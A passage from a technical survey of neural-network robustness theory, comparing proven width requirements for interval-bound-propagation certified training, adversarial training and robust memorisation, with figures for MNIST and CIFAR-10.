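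Their experiments suggest that the fixed distance comes from interval bounds more than from robustness itself. They trained networks against PGD attacks to tell the digits 0 and 1 apart, with inputs scaled to length 1 and perturbations of ℓ2 length r = 0.2. After each step, they pulled every neuron back to within a set distance of its starting point. When this limit was slightly above 25/√m, the networks resisted the attack completely, and when it was smaller, robust accuracy quickly fell to zero. So the movement needed to resist the attack shrinks as the network widens. In contrast, for IBP to certify even the largest box inside the same ℓ2 ball, which has ε ≈ 0.007, the neurons must be able to move by about 1.9, however wide the network is. The comparison is imperfect because resisting PGD is a weaker guarantee than a certificate.

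### Smaller outputs and smaller weights

The theorem's network divides its output by √m. If it divided by m instead, the average starting margin at ε = 0.04 would be −12.5 at every width, rather than growing more negative as width increases. But a given movement of the neurons would also change the margin √m times less, so the required R would be the same. Dividing the output by a positive number never changes the sign of a margin, so it can't change which weights IBP certifies.

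It does change the course of training. Each neuron moves √m times more slowly, and the eigenvalue that drives the loss down becomes m times smaller. The time before the neurons move beyond the safe distance and the time needed to certify the data then both grow in proportion to m. Width therefore no longer appears in the theorem's condition, and for images of MNIST's size the condition fails even at ε = 0. Such a network may still train well, but this proof can't be used to show that it does.

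Smaller initial weights have a similar effect. If the standard deviation of each weight is σ instead of 1, the deficit, the required R and the distance over which the Gram matrix stays stable are all multiplied by σ. The stability distance scales this way because whether a neuron switches depends on how much its weights change relative to their size. The threshold ε* therefore does not change. The sufficient width grows roughly as 1/σ² for small σ, since the weights can move less but the network must still fit the labels.

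Outside such proofs, the size of the initial weights can matter for true robustness. In *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes*, Dohmatob and Bietti (2022) studied networks that learn a quadratic function from unlimited data, with width m and input dimension d growing in proportion. They measured sensitivity by the average squared length of the gradient with respect to the input. Lazy training adds a correction to the random function the network starts with, so the trained network can keep that function's sensitivity. Badly scaled initial weights make this worse. Fully trained networks with quadratic activations were no more sensitive than the function they were learning. Those with too few neurons to represent it were less sensitive but also less accurate. These results are about actual sensitivity, and IBP bounds can be loose even for an insensitive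 network.

### An initialisation that keeps intervals narrow

In deep networks, the widening repeats at every layer. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, measured it as the ratio of each layer's average interval width to the previous layer's. They use the same symmetry between positive and negative weights to prove that a ReLU halves the average interval width at initialisation. For a layer with k inputs per neuron, this ratio is therefore k/2 times the average absolute weight.

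This factor grows with √k under the usual initialisations. At k = 32,768, it is 45 for the Xavier scheme (the widening mentioned earlier), 72 for the orthogonal scheme that Gowal and colleagues used, and 111 for the Kaiming scheme, a method for stabilising ordinary training. Shi and colleagues instead draw the weights from a Gaussian with standard deviation √(2π)/k, which makes the factor exactly 1.

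If both layers of the theorem's network start this way, the average certified margin is −2ε for any m and d. At ε = 0.04 that is −0.08 instead of −3,540. But the network's ordinary output shrinks too. At a width of 80,000, the standard deviation of the unperturbed margin for a typical digit falls from 6.6 to about 0.0002. The average certified margin was about 530 of these standard deviations below zero and is now about 430 below. This small gain comes only from replacing the output weights of ±1 with Gaussian ones.

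Tightness, the ratio of the exact interval to the IBP interval, doesn't improve either. Mao and colleagues prove that no scaling of the weights changes tightness at initialisation, and they give the scheme of Shi and colleagues as an example. This is consistent with the purpose of that scheme, which aims to control the absolute width of the intervals.

In the experiments, the new initialisation had little effect by itself. Shi and colleagues trained a seven-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, at ε = 8/255 and reported the verified error, the share of test images that IBP fails to certify. All but the first of these recipes apply batch normalisation after every layer, which rescales the layer's values to a stable mean and variance.

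| Recipe, 160 epochs | Verified error (mean of 5 runs) |
|---|---|
| Plain IBP, no batch normalisation | 69.4% |
| IBP with batch normalisation | 67.0% |
| The same, with the new initialisation | 67.6% |
| The same, with warm-up penalties instead | 66.3% |
| New initialisation and penalties together | 65.6% |

Shi and colleagues suggest that the smaller output variance may hurt early training, when ε is small and the task is close to ordinary classification. Batch normalisation also undoes part of the benefit. It divides by the standard deviation of the unperturbed values, which the new initialisation has made small, and so widens the intervals again. They report in their appendix that the logarithm of the total growth in interval width in the first epoch was 11.6 with the new initialisation and 16.3 without it. A few epochs later, the figures were 11.2 and 11.9.

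### Raising the radius gradually

The penalties in the table apply during the warm-up, while the radius rises to its target. In the CIFAR-10 runs, Shi and colleagues train for one epoch at ε = 0 and then raise the radius over 20 or 80 epochs, exponentially for the first quarter and linearly afterwards. The remaining epochs use the full radius. One penalty applies when a layer's average interval is more than twice as wide as the input interval. The other applies when neurons that are off throughout the box outweigh those that are always on, or the reverse. Both penalties fade out as ε approaches its target.

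The second penalty addresses IBP training's tendency to waste width by switching neurons off. If a neuron is off throughout the box, its upper and lower bounds after the ReLU are both zero, so switching neurons off is an easy way to tighten the bounds. About 91% of the ReLU neurons ended up off without batch normalisation, and about 76% with it. Shi and colleagues also found that shorter warm-ups worsened this imbalance towards inactive neurons. The number of neurons that contribute to the output can therefore be far below the nominal width.

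A warm-up can't reduce how far the neurons' weights must move, because the lower bound on R compares the final weights with the initial ones and holds for every path between them. But the path affects how hard training is, because training at ε = 0 starts without the deficit and each later increase in the radius brings back part of it. While the weights still look random, an increase of only 0.000011 lowers the average margin by 1 when d = 784 and m = 80,000. Wider networks therefore need smaller increases, in proportion to 1/√m, unless training has already narrowed the intervals by rearranging the weights. Shi and colleagues suggest that long warm-ups serve partly to find a better starting point for training at the full radius.

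Their recipe needs much less warm-up than earlier ones. The best CIFAR-10 run reached a verified error of 65.0% after 160 epochs, compared with 66.6% for an earlier method that took 2,000 epochs and about 20 times as much computing time. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, the best verified error at ε = 1/255 was 82.4% after 80 epochs, compared with the best earlier result of 84.1% after 800 epochs.

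The MNIST results show most clearly that the theorem's cap is not a general limit on certified training. Wang and colleagues kept ε fixed at 0.04 throughout training, and even a width of 80,000 left the training error far from zero. Shi and colleagues used a 20-epoch warm-up to train an ordinary seven-layer network at ten times that radius, and IBP certified 89% of the test images. The experiments also differ in depth, architecture and batch normalisation, so the warm-up alone can't account for the difference in results.

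## Do standard training and attack-based training need less width?

The width proven sufficient for standard training is much smaller than for certified training. On favourable data, a few dozen neurons are enough for a thousand examples. For attack-based training, the proven widths are far larger than the one for interval bound propagation (IBP), but they apply at radii up to half the distance between examples, where the IBP theorem gives no guarantee at any width. These are all upper bounds on the width needed, so a larger bound for one kind of training doesn't show that it needs more neurons.

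### Standard training

For standard training with the squared loss, the Gram matrix argument of Du and colleagues gives a sufficient width of order n^6/(λ0^4 q^3) for inputs of length 1. Setting ε = 0 in the IBP theorem also gives a guarantee for standard training, but it uses the logistic loss and its width bound contains n^8 instead of n^6.

The difference comes from how the two proofs bound each neuron's movement. With the squared loss, the errors shrink exponentially and so do the updates they cause, which limits a neuron's total movement to at most order n/(λ0√(qm)). The proof for IBP instead counts all n examples at their maximum effect throughout training, which gives a bound of order n²/(qλ0√m). For inputs of length 1, both proofs need the movement to stay below about qλ0/n², and solving for m gives the two widths.

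Other proofs require a lower power of n. *From Activation to Initialization* (2024) gives a width requirement of order n⁴ for two-layer ReLU networks, and cites a result for deep ReLU networks in which only one hidden layer needs width of order n³.

According to Wang and colleagues, Ji and Telgarsky (2019) reduced the required width much further, to a polylogarithmic function, meaning a power of a logarithm. Their result concerns the linearised network, in which every neuron keeps its initial on/off state, so the output is linear in the weight changes. They assume that, at infinite width, some weight change of limited size classifies every training example correctly with a margin of at least μ. The required width is then polynomial in 1/μ, but only polylogarithmic in n, 1/q and 1/η, where η is the target error. Under this assumption, they need only a single direction of weight change that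 suits the actual labels, whereas Du and colleagues need a network that can fit any labels, which is why λ0 appears in their bound.

The required width can still depend on the number of examples through μ. Take n inputs of length 1 at right angles to each other. Their gradients in the linearised network are also at right angles, and each has a squared length of 1/2. A weight change of length 1 therefore can't give all n examples a margin above 1/√(2n), whatever the labels are, so a width polynomial in 1/μ is again polynomial in n.

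Yet such inputs need very few neurons, as *Convergence of Shallow ReLU Networks on Weakly Interacting Data* (Dana, Pillaud-Vivien and Bach, 2025) proves by another route. If the inputs are nearly at right angles, 4 log(n/q) neurons suffice for training both layers with the squared loss. The logarithm arises because each example needs at least one neuron that is active on it and whose output weight has the same sign as its label. A random neuron meets both conditions with probability 1/4, so with m random neurons, the chance that some example has no such neuron is at most n(3/4)^m. This falls below q once m exceeds about 3.5 log(n/q). Because the examples barely interact, each keeps at least one suitable neuron throughout training, so the loss continues to fall.

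For a thousand inputs at right angles to each other and a failure probability of 1%, this gives 47 neurons. The formula of Du and colleagues gives about 10^25, even without its constant factor.

But the assumption is demanding, because random inputs satisfy it with high probability only if d is at least a constant times n². If that constant were 1, a dimension of 784 would allow at most 28 examples. Images of handwritten digits are far from at right angles to one another, because their ink overlaps. Dana and colleagues also require each output weight to start at least as large as the length of its neuron's weight vector. PyTorch's default initialisation doesn't ensure this. When inputs are strongly correlated, all the neurons may turn towards a single direction early in training, and the network then never fits the data.

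These results concern the training set. For new data, *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proves that deep ReLU networks learn at the best possible rate when the width is polynomial in n, d and the depth.

### Two theorems for attack-based training

In attack-based training, the perturbed inputs depend on the current weights. A tiny weight change can make a perturbed input jump, so the loss can be discontinuous and needn't fall at every step. The usual Gram matrix argument therefore no longer works.

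Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, therefore divide the problem into two parts. They first show that training comes within η of the lowest robust loss that any weights in a neighbourhood of the starting point achieve. For a deep network with H layers, this takes a width of order R^9 H^16/η^7, and at least of order d², where R sets the size of the neighbourhood. The algorithm must also pull the weights back into the neighbourhood after each step. A two-layer network with a smooth activation needs a width of only order R^4/η², without pulling the weights back.

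The other part is to show that the neighbourhood contains a robust network. For a two-layer network whose activation is the square of the ReLU, Gao and colleagues obtain a total width of order (1/η)^(d+1) log(1/η), which grows exponentially with the input dimension d. The perturbation radius affects only a constant factor, for which they give no formula.

The exponent is d + 1 because random neurons approximate a robust classifier well on average, but robustness requires a good approximation at every point. If a function with limited slope is wrong by η at one point of the unit sphere, it is wrong by a similar amount in a patch of size about η around that point. The patch covers a share of the sphere of order η^(d−1). To rule out such a patch, the average squared error must be below about η² times this share, or η^(d+1). The number of neurons needed is inversely proportional to that error.

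To compare this with a guarantee of zero error, suppose every misclassified example has a loss of at least 1. An average loss below 1/n then means the attack doesn't fool the network on any training example. Setting η = 1/n gives a width of at least n^(d+1), which is about 10^236 for two MNIST images (n = 2, d = 784).

Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues (2020), in *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training*, removed the exponential dependence on d, and they did so for the ordinary ReLU. Let s be the smallest ℓ2 distance between any two training inputs, which have length 1, and let r be the ℓ2 radius of the perturbations. The sufficient width is

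poly(d, (n/η)^(1/γ)), where γ ≤ s(s − 2r)

Here poly stands for some polynomial. The exponent 1/γ grows without limit as the balls around the two closest examples approach each other. With s = 1, the exponent is about 1.1 at r = 0.05, 2 at r = 0.25 and 10 at r = 0.45. If n = 1,000 and η = 0.01, (n/η)^(1/γ) rises from about 360,000 at r = 0.05 to 10^50 at r = 0.45.

A small distance s makes the bound large even without perturbations, because at r = 0 the exponent is 1/s², which is 100 for s = 0.1. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their bound therefore doesn't return to the usual one for standard training as the radius shrinks. The distance s also covers pairs with the same label, so two nearly identical images of the digit 7 make the bound much worse. To address this, they leave out the few examples that are too close to others and count them as errors.

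| Training and source | Setting | Norm | Loss | Sufficient width | How the radius enters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, Du and colleagues | Two-layer ReLU, any labels | None | Squared | Order n^6/(λ0^4 q^3) | No radius |
| Standard, Ji and Telgarsky | Two-layer ReLU, margin μ | None | Logistic | Polynomial in 1/μ, polylogarithmic in n, 1/η and 1/q | No radius |
| Standard, Dana and colleagues | Two-layer ReLU, inputs nearly at right angles | None | Squared | 4 log(n/q) | No radius |
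| Attack-based, Gao and colleagues | Two-layer, squared ReLU | Any, within the unit sphere | Smooth, convex, limited slope | Order (1/η)^(d+1) log(1/η) | Through an unspecified constant |
| Attack-based, Zhang and colleagues | Two-layer ReLU | ℓ2 | Convex, limited slope | poly(d, (n/η)^(1/γ)) | γ ≤ s(s − 2r), so r < s/2 |
| Certified, Wang and colleagues | Two-layer ReLU, IBP | ℓ∞ | Logistic | Order m0/(1 − ε/ε*)² | Only ε < ε* |

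The theorems are harder to compare directly because they use different norms. A box with ℓ∞ radius ε fits inside an ℓ2 ball of radius ε√d. For MNIST at ε = 0.04, that ball has a radius of 1.12, or about 0.12 after scaling a typical digit to length 1. The theorem of Zhang and colleagues would roughly cover this radius, with an enormous width, if no two scaled digits were closer than 0.24. The IBP theorem covers only radii many orders of magnitude smaller.

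The two theorems on attack-based training bound the loss under the attack used in training. This loss equals the true robust loss only if the attack always finds the worst input.

Robust fitting needs some extra width. Gao and colleagues prove that if an architecture can robustly fit every sufficiently separated dataset of n d-dimensional points, its VC dimension (the largest number of points it can label in every possible way) is at least of order nd. A two-layer network of width m has about md weights, so m must be at least of order n, up to logarithmic factors. By the same count, ordinary fitting requires a width of only about n/d.

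### A moving adversary and a polynomial

Zhang and colleagues first compare the real network with the linearised one. The two must agree everywhere in the allowed region, because an attacker can choose any point there, whereas standard training needs agreement only at the n training inputs. They therefore cover the sphere with a fine grid whose size is exponential in d log m. Earlier bounds on the chance of disagreement at one point were too weak for a grid this large unless m was exponential in d. Zhang and colleagues tighten the bound to about exp(−m^(1/3)), so m needs to exceed only about d³, up to logarithms. If no neuron moves by more than R/m^(2/3), the two networks then differ by at most order R²/m^(1/6) at every input.

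The next part of the proof treats training as a repeated game. In each round, the attacker sees the current weights and picks perturbed inputs, and the trainer takes one gradient step on those inputs. Once the inputs are fixed, the loss of the linearised network is convex in the weights, so the proof can use a standard result about online gradient descent, which is gradient descent on a loss that changes from round to round.

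Suppose some fixed weights W* near the initialization are robust. Whenever the current network has a higher loss than W* on the same perturbed inputs, a gradient step reduces the squared distance to W* by twice the step size times the excess loss, apart from a small correction. Since this distance can't be negative, the excess can't stay above η for more than about R²/η² steps. This holds however the attacker changes the inputs between steps, because W* has low loss on all of them. The argument doesn't use λ0.

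It remains to show that W* exists. Zhang and colleagues first write down a robust function:

f*(x) = Σ y_i p(x_i·x), summed over the examples i = 1, …, n

The polynomial p should be close to 1 when x is within r of x_i, and close to 0 when x is within r of any other example. The distance between two inputs of length 1 determines their inner product, so x_i·x is at least 1 − r²/2 in the first case and at most 1 − (s − r)²/2 in the second. The polynomial must rise from near 0 to near 1 across a gap of width s(s − 2r)/2, which is how γ enters the bound.

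A polynomial needs a high degree to approximate a step across a narrow gap. The proof uses a degree of up to (24/γ) log(48n/η), with coefficients that can be exponential in the degree. For n = 1,000, η = 0.01, s = 1 and r = 0.05, the degree is up to 410 and the bound on the coefficients is of order 10^741. In the proof, the neurons must move far enough to reproduce such coefficients, so R is at least as large. The difference between the real and linearised networks must also be small, which requires m to exceed about R^12/η^6. The resulting bound on the width raises n/η to a power of more than 1,000/γ. This is polynomial in n for a fixed γ, but it doesn't help in choosing a practical width.

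A better polynomial wouldn't help much, because the current one's degree is already close to a known lower bound. Zhang and colleagues suggest that reducing the exponential dependence on 1/γ may require a better understanding of which functions overparameterised networks can represent.

### Why the proof does not carry over to IBP

The certified margin generally doesn't correspond to any single perturbed input, so Wang and colleagues hold that the proofs for attack-based training don't carry over to IBP. Gao and colleagues had earlier remarked that their convergence analysis could be extended to certified training. Both positions have some merit, because the proofs have two parts and IBP affects them differently.

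The game between trainer and attacker can probably be adapted to IBP training. In a two-layer network with an increasing activation, the IBP margin is the exact worst case against a stronger attacker, who can give each of the m neurons its own perturbed copy of the input. Once the attacker has chosen these copies, a network with a smooth activation is still almost linear in its weights near initialization. The argument about the distance to W* should then apply, with the lowest IBP loss near initialization as the benchmark.

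The existence of a good W* is the harder problem. The polynomial construction controls the network's output when all neurons receive the same input, but it doesn't keep the neurons' separate intervals from adding up. With the weight scales that Zhang and colleagues use, the average certified margin of an untrained network is −εd m^(1/6)/√(2π), by the same calculation as for the IBP theorem's network. Moving every neuron by R/m^(2/3) raises the margin by at most R(1 + ε√d). Their proof also needs m^(1/6) to be larger than R². At such widths, training can't make up the deficit unless ε is below about 1/(dR). With R as large as in the example above, that radius is too small to be useful.

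### Can a network close to its random start be robust?

A theorem by Wang, Mianjy and colleagues seems to contradict both results for attack-based training. They proved that in the lazy regime, where each neuron stays within C/√m of its initial value, the robust test error is at least 90% for any distribution on the unit sphere. One such distribution puts equal weight on each of n fixed training inputs, which makes the test error equal to the training error. The robust training error is therefore also at least 90%, with high probability.

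Wang, Mianjy and colleagues discuss the conflict with Gao and colleagues, who assume in their general theorem that a robust classifier exists in the infinitely wide limit. Wang, Mianjy and colleagues suggest that this assumption may be false and that the differences between the two networks may be unimportant.

The difference in initialization matters a great deal, however, because the vulnerability comes from the steep random function that the network computes before training. Gao and colleagues start with pairs of identical neurons with opposite output weights, so the random function and its gradient are exactly zero at every input. Zhang and colleagues use smaller output weights, which shrink the random function by a factor of about m^(1/3). Their neurons may also move much further than C/√m relative to their initial size, so training can overwrite what remains of the random function.

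The theorems also cover different widths and distances. The vulnerability theorem keeps C fixed as d grows and applies only up to widths of order exp(d^0.24), far below the width that Gao and colleagues need. For the squared ReLU, they also prove, rather than assume, that a robust classifier exists. The results are therefore compatible, and keeping the weights close to their initial values doesn't by itself rule out robustness on the training set.

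Experiments by Wang, Mianjy and colleagues support their theorem for ordinary random initialization. They adversarially trained networks of width 1,000, letting each neuron's weight vector move at most 0.32 from its initial value. Robust accuracy on test images fell to zero just above a perturbation length of about 5/√d, which is 0.18 for full-size images of length 1.

The IBP theorem uses this ordinary initialization, but pairing the neurons wouldn't help. IBP bounds the two copies separately, so their intervals add instead of cancelling, and the average initial deficit stays the same.

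### Fitting noisy labels

Hou, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, raise a different objection to wide networks whose weights stay close to their initial values. They study standard training on noisy numerical labels and measure the adversarial risk, which is the expected squared difference between the true value at a new input and the network's worst prediction within distance r of that input.

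If training stops at the right time, a sufficiently wide network achieves the best rate that any method can reach. When d ≥ 2, this rate is n^(−2β/(2β+d)) + r², where β measures the smoothness of the true function. If training continues until the network fits every label exactly, the risk is at least of order log(n r^d), which grows without limit when n r^d does.

The logarithm comes from the largest label error near a new input. A ball of radius r around the input contains N training points, where N is of order n r^d. A network that fits all the labels reproduces the noise at each of these points, and the attacker can move to the one with the largest error. The largest of N Gaussian errors is about √(2 log N) standard deviations, so its square grows like log N.

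For d = 5 and β = 3, the optimal stopping time is of order n^0.55, while the theorem guarantees a high risk only after about n^2.2. In experiments by Hou and colleagues, the risk fell and then rose on two synthetic datasets and on medical data from diabetes patients. The same happened with a network of width 100,000 trained on ten points. In the higher-dimensional cases, the risk levelled off at a high value instead of continuing to grow.

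This divergence result is consistent with the theorems about robust training error, which make different assumptions about the data. Zhang and colleagues assume that all training inputs are more than 2r apart, so a ball of radius r contains at most one of them. Gao and colleagues let the regions around two inputs overlap only if the inputs have the same label. The divergence result needs the number of training points in a ball of radius r to grow without limit. Balls around points with different noisy labels then overlap, so no network can fit all the points robustly. In image-sized dimensions, n r^d is close to zero for any realistic dataset and a small radius, so the divergence result doesn't show that certified training of an image classifier should stop early.

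Other results about new inputs are mixed. Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, prove that wide two-layer networks can predict well on unperturbed high-dimensional data and still be vulnerable to attack. *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* (2024) proves that, for a small enough radius, infinitely many overparameterised networks have both zero adversarial training error and near-optimal accuracy on unperturbed test data, but it does not show that training finds them.

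The small widths that are enough for standard training don't give robustness either, even on the training examples. In *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) prove that gradient flow leads to non-robust networks at any width when the inputs are nearly orthogonal. A few dozen neurons can be enough for standard training on this kind of data. The theorem limits the number of examples, but in their experiments the networks were also non-robust when the training set was much larger than the input dimension. They trained two-layer networks until the loss was below 10^−30, and width did not affect the size of the smallest perturbation that changed the samples' labels. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) extends this theory and reaches the same conclusion about width.

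## What is the smallest width at which a robust network exists?

If depth is unlimited, d + 6 neurons per layer are enough to robustly fit any dataset of input dimension d, at any radius where the balls around examples with different labels don't touch. The number of examples, n, then affects only the depth. When the radius is at most about 1/√d of the distance between the classes, a width of order log n is enough, but at larger radii some datasets need a width proportional to d.

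These results concern robust memorisation, which means correctly labelling every training point and the whole ball around it. Training may not find a network that does this, and interval bounds may not be able to certify it.

### The robustness ratio

How hard a dataset is depends on the robustness ratio ρ, the radius divided by half the smallest distance between differently labelled examples. The radius alone doesn't determine it, because if we multiply all the inputs and the radius by ten, a network that was robust on the old data becomes robust on the new data once we divide its first-layer weights by ten. At ρ = 1, the balls around the two closest differently labelled examples touch, so a continuous function can't give the balls different labels. Examples with the same label can be arbitrarily close together, which the theorem of Zhang and colleagues on attack-based training doesn't allow.

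Egosi and colleagues divide the radius by the full distance between classes, so their ratio is at most 1/2. Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, divide it by half that distance, which gives ρ. All figures below use ρ, and distances are ℓ2 unless the text names another norm.

### Wider than the input

Egosi and colleagues prove that a width of d + 6 suffices for every ρ below 1. Their network goes through the training examples one at a time and checks whether the input lies in the ball around each. In every layer, d neurons pass the input on unchanged, while the other six compute its squared distance to the current example, coordinate by coordinate, and store the label found so far.

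A ReLU network can't square a number exactly, because its output is piecewise linear. It can approximate the square closely with few layers, and the gap between balls of different labels means that a small error doesn't change the predicted label. As ρ approaches 1, this gap closes, so the approximation must be more accurate and the network deeper. The depth is of order n d log(d/(1 − ρ)).

For the 60,000 training images of MNIST (d = 784), the construction has 790 neurons per layer and, at ρ = 0.9, about 600 million layers, up to a constant factor. Widening each layer to 8d + 1 neurons, or 6,273, removes the factor d from the depth. A width of d + 1 neurons is also enough, but the depth of that construction grows exponentially with d.

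Depth is essential here, because a network with a single hidden layer needs a width of order n, up to logarithmic factors, by the counting argument of Gao and colleagues. How many neurons a two-layer network needs if it must also be smooth is a further question.

### Narrower than the input

For widths m from 7 to d + 5, Egosi and colleagues prove that a robust network exists for every dataset if

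ρ ≤ 0.15 √((m − 6)/d) · n^(−2/(m − 6))

With n = 60,000 and d = 784, the ratio is about 1.5 × 10^−12 at width 7, 0.01 at width 30, and 0.1 at width 389. The number of examples matters less as the network widens. Doubling n cuts the guaranteed radius by a factor of four at width 7, but by only 6% at width 30.

A width that grows like log n is enough to keep the radius independent of n. For instance, if m = 6 + 2 ln n, the last factor in the formula equals 1/e for every n.

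This growth is also necessary as long as the width is below d. Egosi and colleagues construct a dataset on which no network of width m is robust, at any depth, if

ρ > 4,832 n^(−2/m)

Ordinary memorisation doesn't require width to grow with the number of points, n. In *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021) fit n points with a network of width 12 for every n. A network that narrow can't stay robust at a fixed ratio as n grows.

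But the constant 4,832 makes the limit weak for datasets of ordinary size. With 60,000 examples, it rules out only widths of 1 and 2. Ruling out a width of 12 at any ratio below 1 would require more than 10^22 examples.

### A projection that keeps the balls apart

Egosi and colleagues derive both results from the first layer, which multiplies the input by a matrix with m rows. If m is smaller than d, some different inputs have the same product, so the network gives them the same output. A robust network therefore needs a matrix that never maps points from two differently labelled balls to the same vector.

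To find one, Egosi and colleagues choose a random subspace of k = m − 6 dimensions and project the data orthogonally onto it. For two examples with different labels, any line from a point in one ball to a point in the other makes an angle of at most arcsin ρ with the line between the centres. The balls stay apart if the projection reduces none of these directions to zero. This is guaranteed if the unit vector along the line between the centres still has a length greater than ρ after projection.

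A random projection typically shortens such a vector to about √(k/d). The chance that the projected length is below t√(k/d) is at most (t√e)^k, which falls quickly as k grows. There are fewer than n² pairs of examples, so if each pair fails with probability at most 1/n², some projection works for all of them. Setting (t√e)^k equal to 1/n² gives t = n^(−2/k)/√e, and the balls stay apart as long as ρ is below √(k/(de)) n^(−2/k). The theorem's additional factor of 1/4 leaves enough space between the projected balls to keep the depth moderate. The rest of the network applies the earlier construction to the k-dimensional data, with k + 6 neurons per layer.

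The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that some linear map to about log n dimensions nearly preserves all the distances between n points. That isn't enough here, because the map may stretch the balls around the points. For example, suppose the points (0, 0) and (1, 0) each have a ball of radius r, and the map sends (x₁, x₂) to x₁ − x₂/r. The images of the two points are still at distance 1, but (0, −r), which lies in the first ball, has the same image as (1, 0). An orthogonal projection avoids this problem because it never increases distances.

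The dataset for the lower limit consists of two concentric spheres in m + 1 dimensions, one for each class. Any matrix with m rows maps at least one line through the origin to zero. The examples are dense enough on both spheres that, for any such line, some point in a ball on the inner sphere and some example on the outer sphere differ by a vector along that line. Covering the inner sphere with balls takes on the order of (1/√ρ)^m examples, up to a constant raised to the power m. Setting this number equal to n and solving for ρ gives a radius of order n^(−2/m).

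### A first layer that needs ρ²d neurons

Kim and colleagues found a different dataset that requires far more neurons at larger radii. On it, the first hidden layer of any robust network has a width of at least

ρ² min(n − 1, d)

The later layers don't matter, however wide or numerous they are. In the simplest case, n − 1 = d, the dataset consists of the origin, with one label, and the d points with one coordinate equal to 1 and the rest 0, with the other label. As images, these are an all-black image and every image with exactly one white pixel and the rest black.

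Every white-pixel image is at distance 1 from the black one, so the balls have radius ρ/2. Subtracting every point in the ball around the black image from every point in the ball around a white-pixel image gives a ball of radius ρ centered on the white-pixel image. The first layer must not map any vector in this larger ball to zero, so its null space (the set of vectors it maps to zero) must be at least ρ away from every white-pixel image.

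With m neurons in the first layer, the null space has at least d − m dimensions. If we project all d white-pixel images onto a subspace of d − m dimensions, their squared projected lengths add up to d − m. The average is 1 − m/d, so at least one image has a squared projected length of at least 1 − m/d. By Pythagoras' theorem, its squared distance from the subspace is at most m/d. Therefore ρ² ≤ m/d, or m ≥ ρ²d.

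With four pixels, the formula allows a first layer with a single neuron for ρ up to 1/2. A neuron that adds up the pixels is enough. Its sum lies between −ρ and ρ in the ball around the black image, and between 1 − ρ and 1 + ρ in the balls around the others. These ranges don't overlap when ρ is below 1/2.

If there are fewer than d + 1 examples, Kim and colleagues use only n − 1 of the white-pixel points. If there are more, they place the extra examples far from the origin, where they don't affect the argument.

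Egosi and colleagues' upper and lower limits on the radius differ by a factor of order √(m/d), and they left open whether the dependence on d is unavoidable. It is unavoidable when n is greater than d, because a first layer of m neurons can't be robust on the white-pixel dataset at any ratio above √(m/d).

Kim and colleagues nearly match their lower bound with a construction whose width is ρ²d up to logarithmic factors. They also use an orthogonal projection onto m dimensions, which multiplies the distances between examples by about √(m/d) but leaves the radius of each ball unchanged. The projected balls stay apart if ρ is at most 0.4√(m/d), so m must grow in proportion to ρ²d. Their proof for larger radii also requires m to be at least 600 log n. For MNIST that is about 6,600, more dimensions than the images have, so their construction saves no neurons there, although the formula of Egosi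 and colleagues does save some.

### Boxes instead of balls

Certified training usually concerns ℓ∞ balls, which are boxes. If we also measure the distance between classes in the ℓ∞ norm, the white-pixel dataset gives the same bound of ρ² min(n − 1, d) for ρ up to 1/2. Kim and colleagues prove that the first layer needs min(n − 1, d) neurons when ρ is above 1/2. Yu, Gao and Zhang (2024) had shown that width d is necessary when n > d and ρ ≥ 0.8.

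The jump at 1/2 occurs because a first layer with fewer than d neurons maps some nonzero vector z to zero. We can scale z so that its largest coordinate is 1. Then z/2 differs from the image whose white pixel is at that coordinate by 1/2 there and by at most 1/2 elsewhere. The null space therefore comes within ℓ∞ distance 1/2 of some white-pixel image, so the first layer can't be robust beyond ρ = 1/2.

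Common radii fall in this range. MNIST pixels lie between 0 and 1, so no two images are more than 1 apart in the ℓ∞ norm, and half the distance between classes is at most 0.5. A radius of ε = 0.3 therefore corresponds to a ratio of at least 0.6.

### Widths for 60,000 examples and 784 coordinates

The table gives the necessary and sufficient widths for a dataset of MNIST's size. The necessary widths apply to some datasets of this size, and the sufficient widths apply to all of them.

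| ρ | Necessary, ℓ2 | Sufficient, ℓ2 | Necessary, ℓ∞ | Sufficient, ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2 | 30 | 2 | 788 |
| 0.1 | 8 | 389 | 8 | 788 |
| 0.5 | 196 | 790 | 196 | 788 |
| 0.9 | 636 | 790 | 784 | 788 |

The necessary widths in the first row come from the two-spheres dataset, and the others from the white-pixel dataset. At ρ = 0.9, the exact ℓ2 bound is 635.04 neurons, which rounds up to 636.

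In the ℓ∞ norm with ρ above 1/2, the smallest width that works for every dataset is either 784 or 785, since the extremely deep construction with d + 1 = 785 neurons per layer also covers this case. At ρ = 0.1, however, the bounds for boxes differ by a factor of about 100. The corners of a box are √d times as far from its centre as its sides are, so a projection that must separate the balls enclosing the boxes works only for very small boxes.

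### Why logarithmic and linear widths don't conflict

Egosi and colleagues find that a width of order log n is enough, while the white-pixel dataset requires a width proportional to d. The radius in the first result doesn't shrink as the number of examples, n, grows, but it is only about 1/√d of the distance between classes. At that radius, ρ²d is about 1, so the linear bound requires only one neuron. The linear bound matters when ρ is a fixed fraction, such as 0.5, and the input dimension is large.

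Together, the results imply that the required width for ℓ2 balls is roughly the larger of log n and ρ²d, up to constants and logarithmic factors, when n is greater than d. The required width never exceeds d + 6. For 784-pixel images, ln n is only about 11 at n = 60,000 and 14 at n = 1,000,000, so the radius usually affects the width more than the number of examples does.

### How many parameters robustness costs

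Because the narrow networks above are so deep, width gives an incomplete picture of their size. Kim and colleagues count all the entries of the weight matrices and biases, including zeros. Leaving out logarithmic and constant factors, and the roughly d parameters that every network needs to read its input, the following numbers are sufficient:

| Robustness ratio | Sufficient parameters | Range for n = 60,000, d = 784 |
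|---|---|---|
| Up to 1/(5n√d) | √n | Up to 0.00000012 |
| 1/(5n√d) to 1/(5√d) | n | 0.00000012 to 0.007 |
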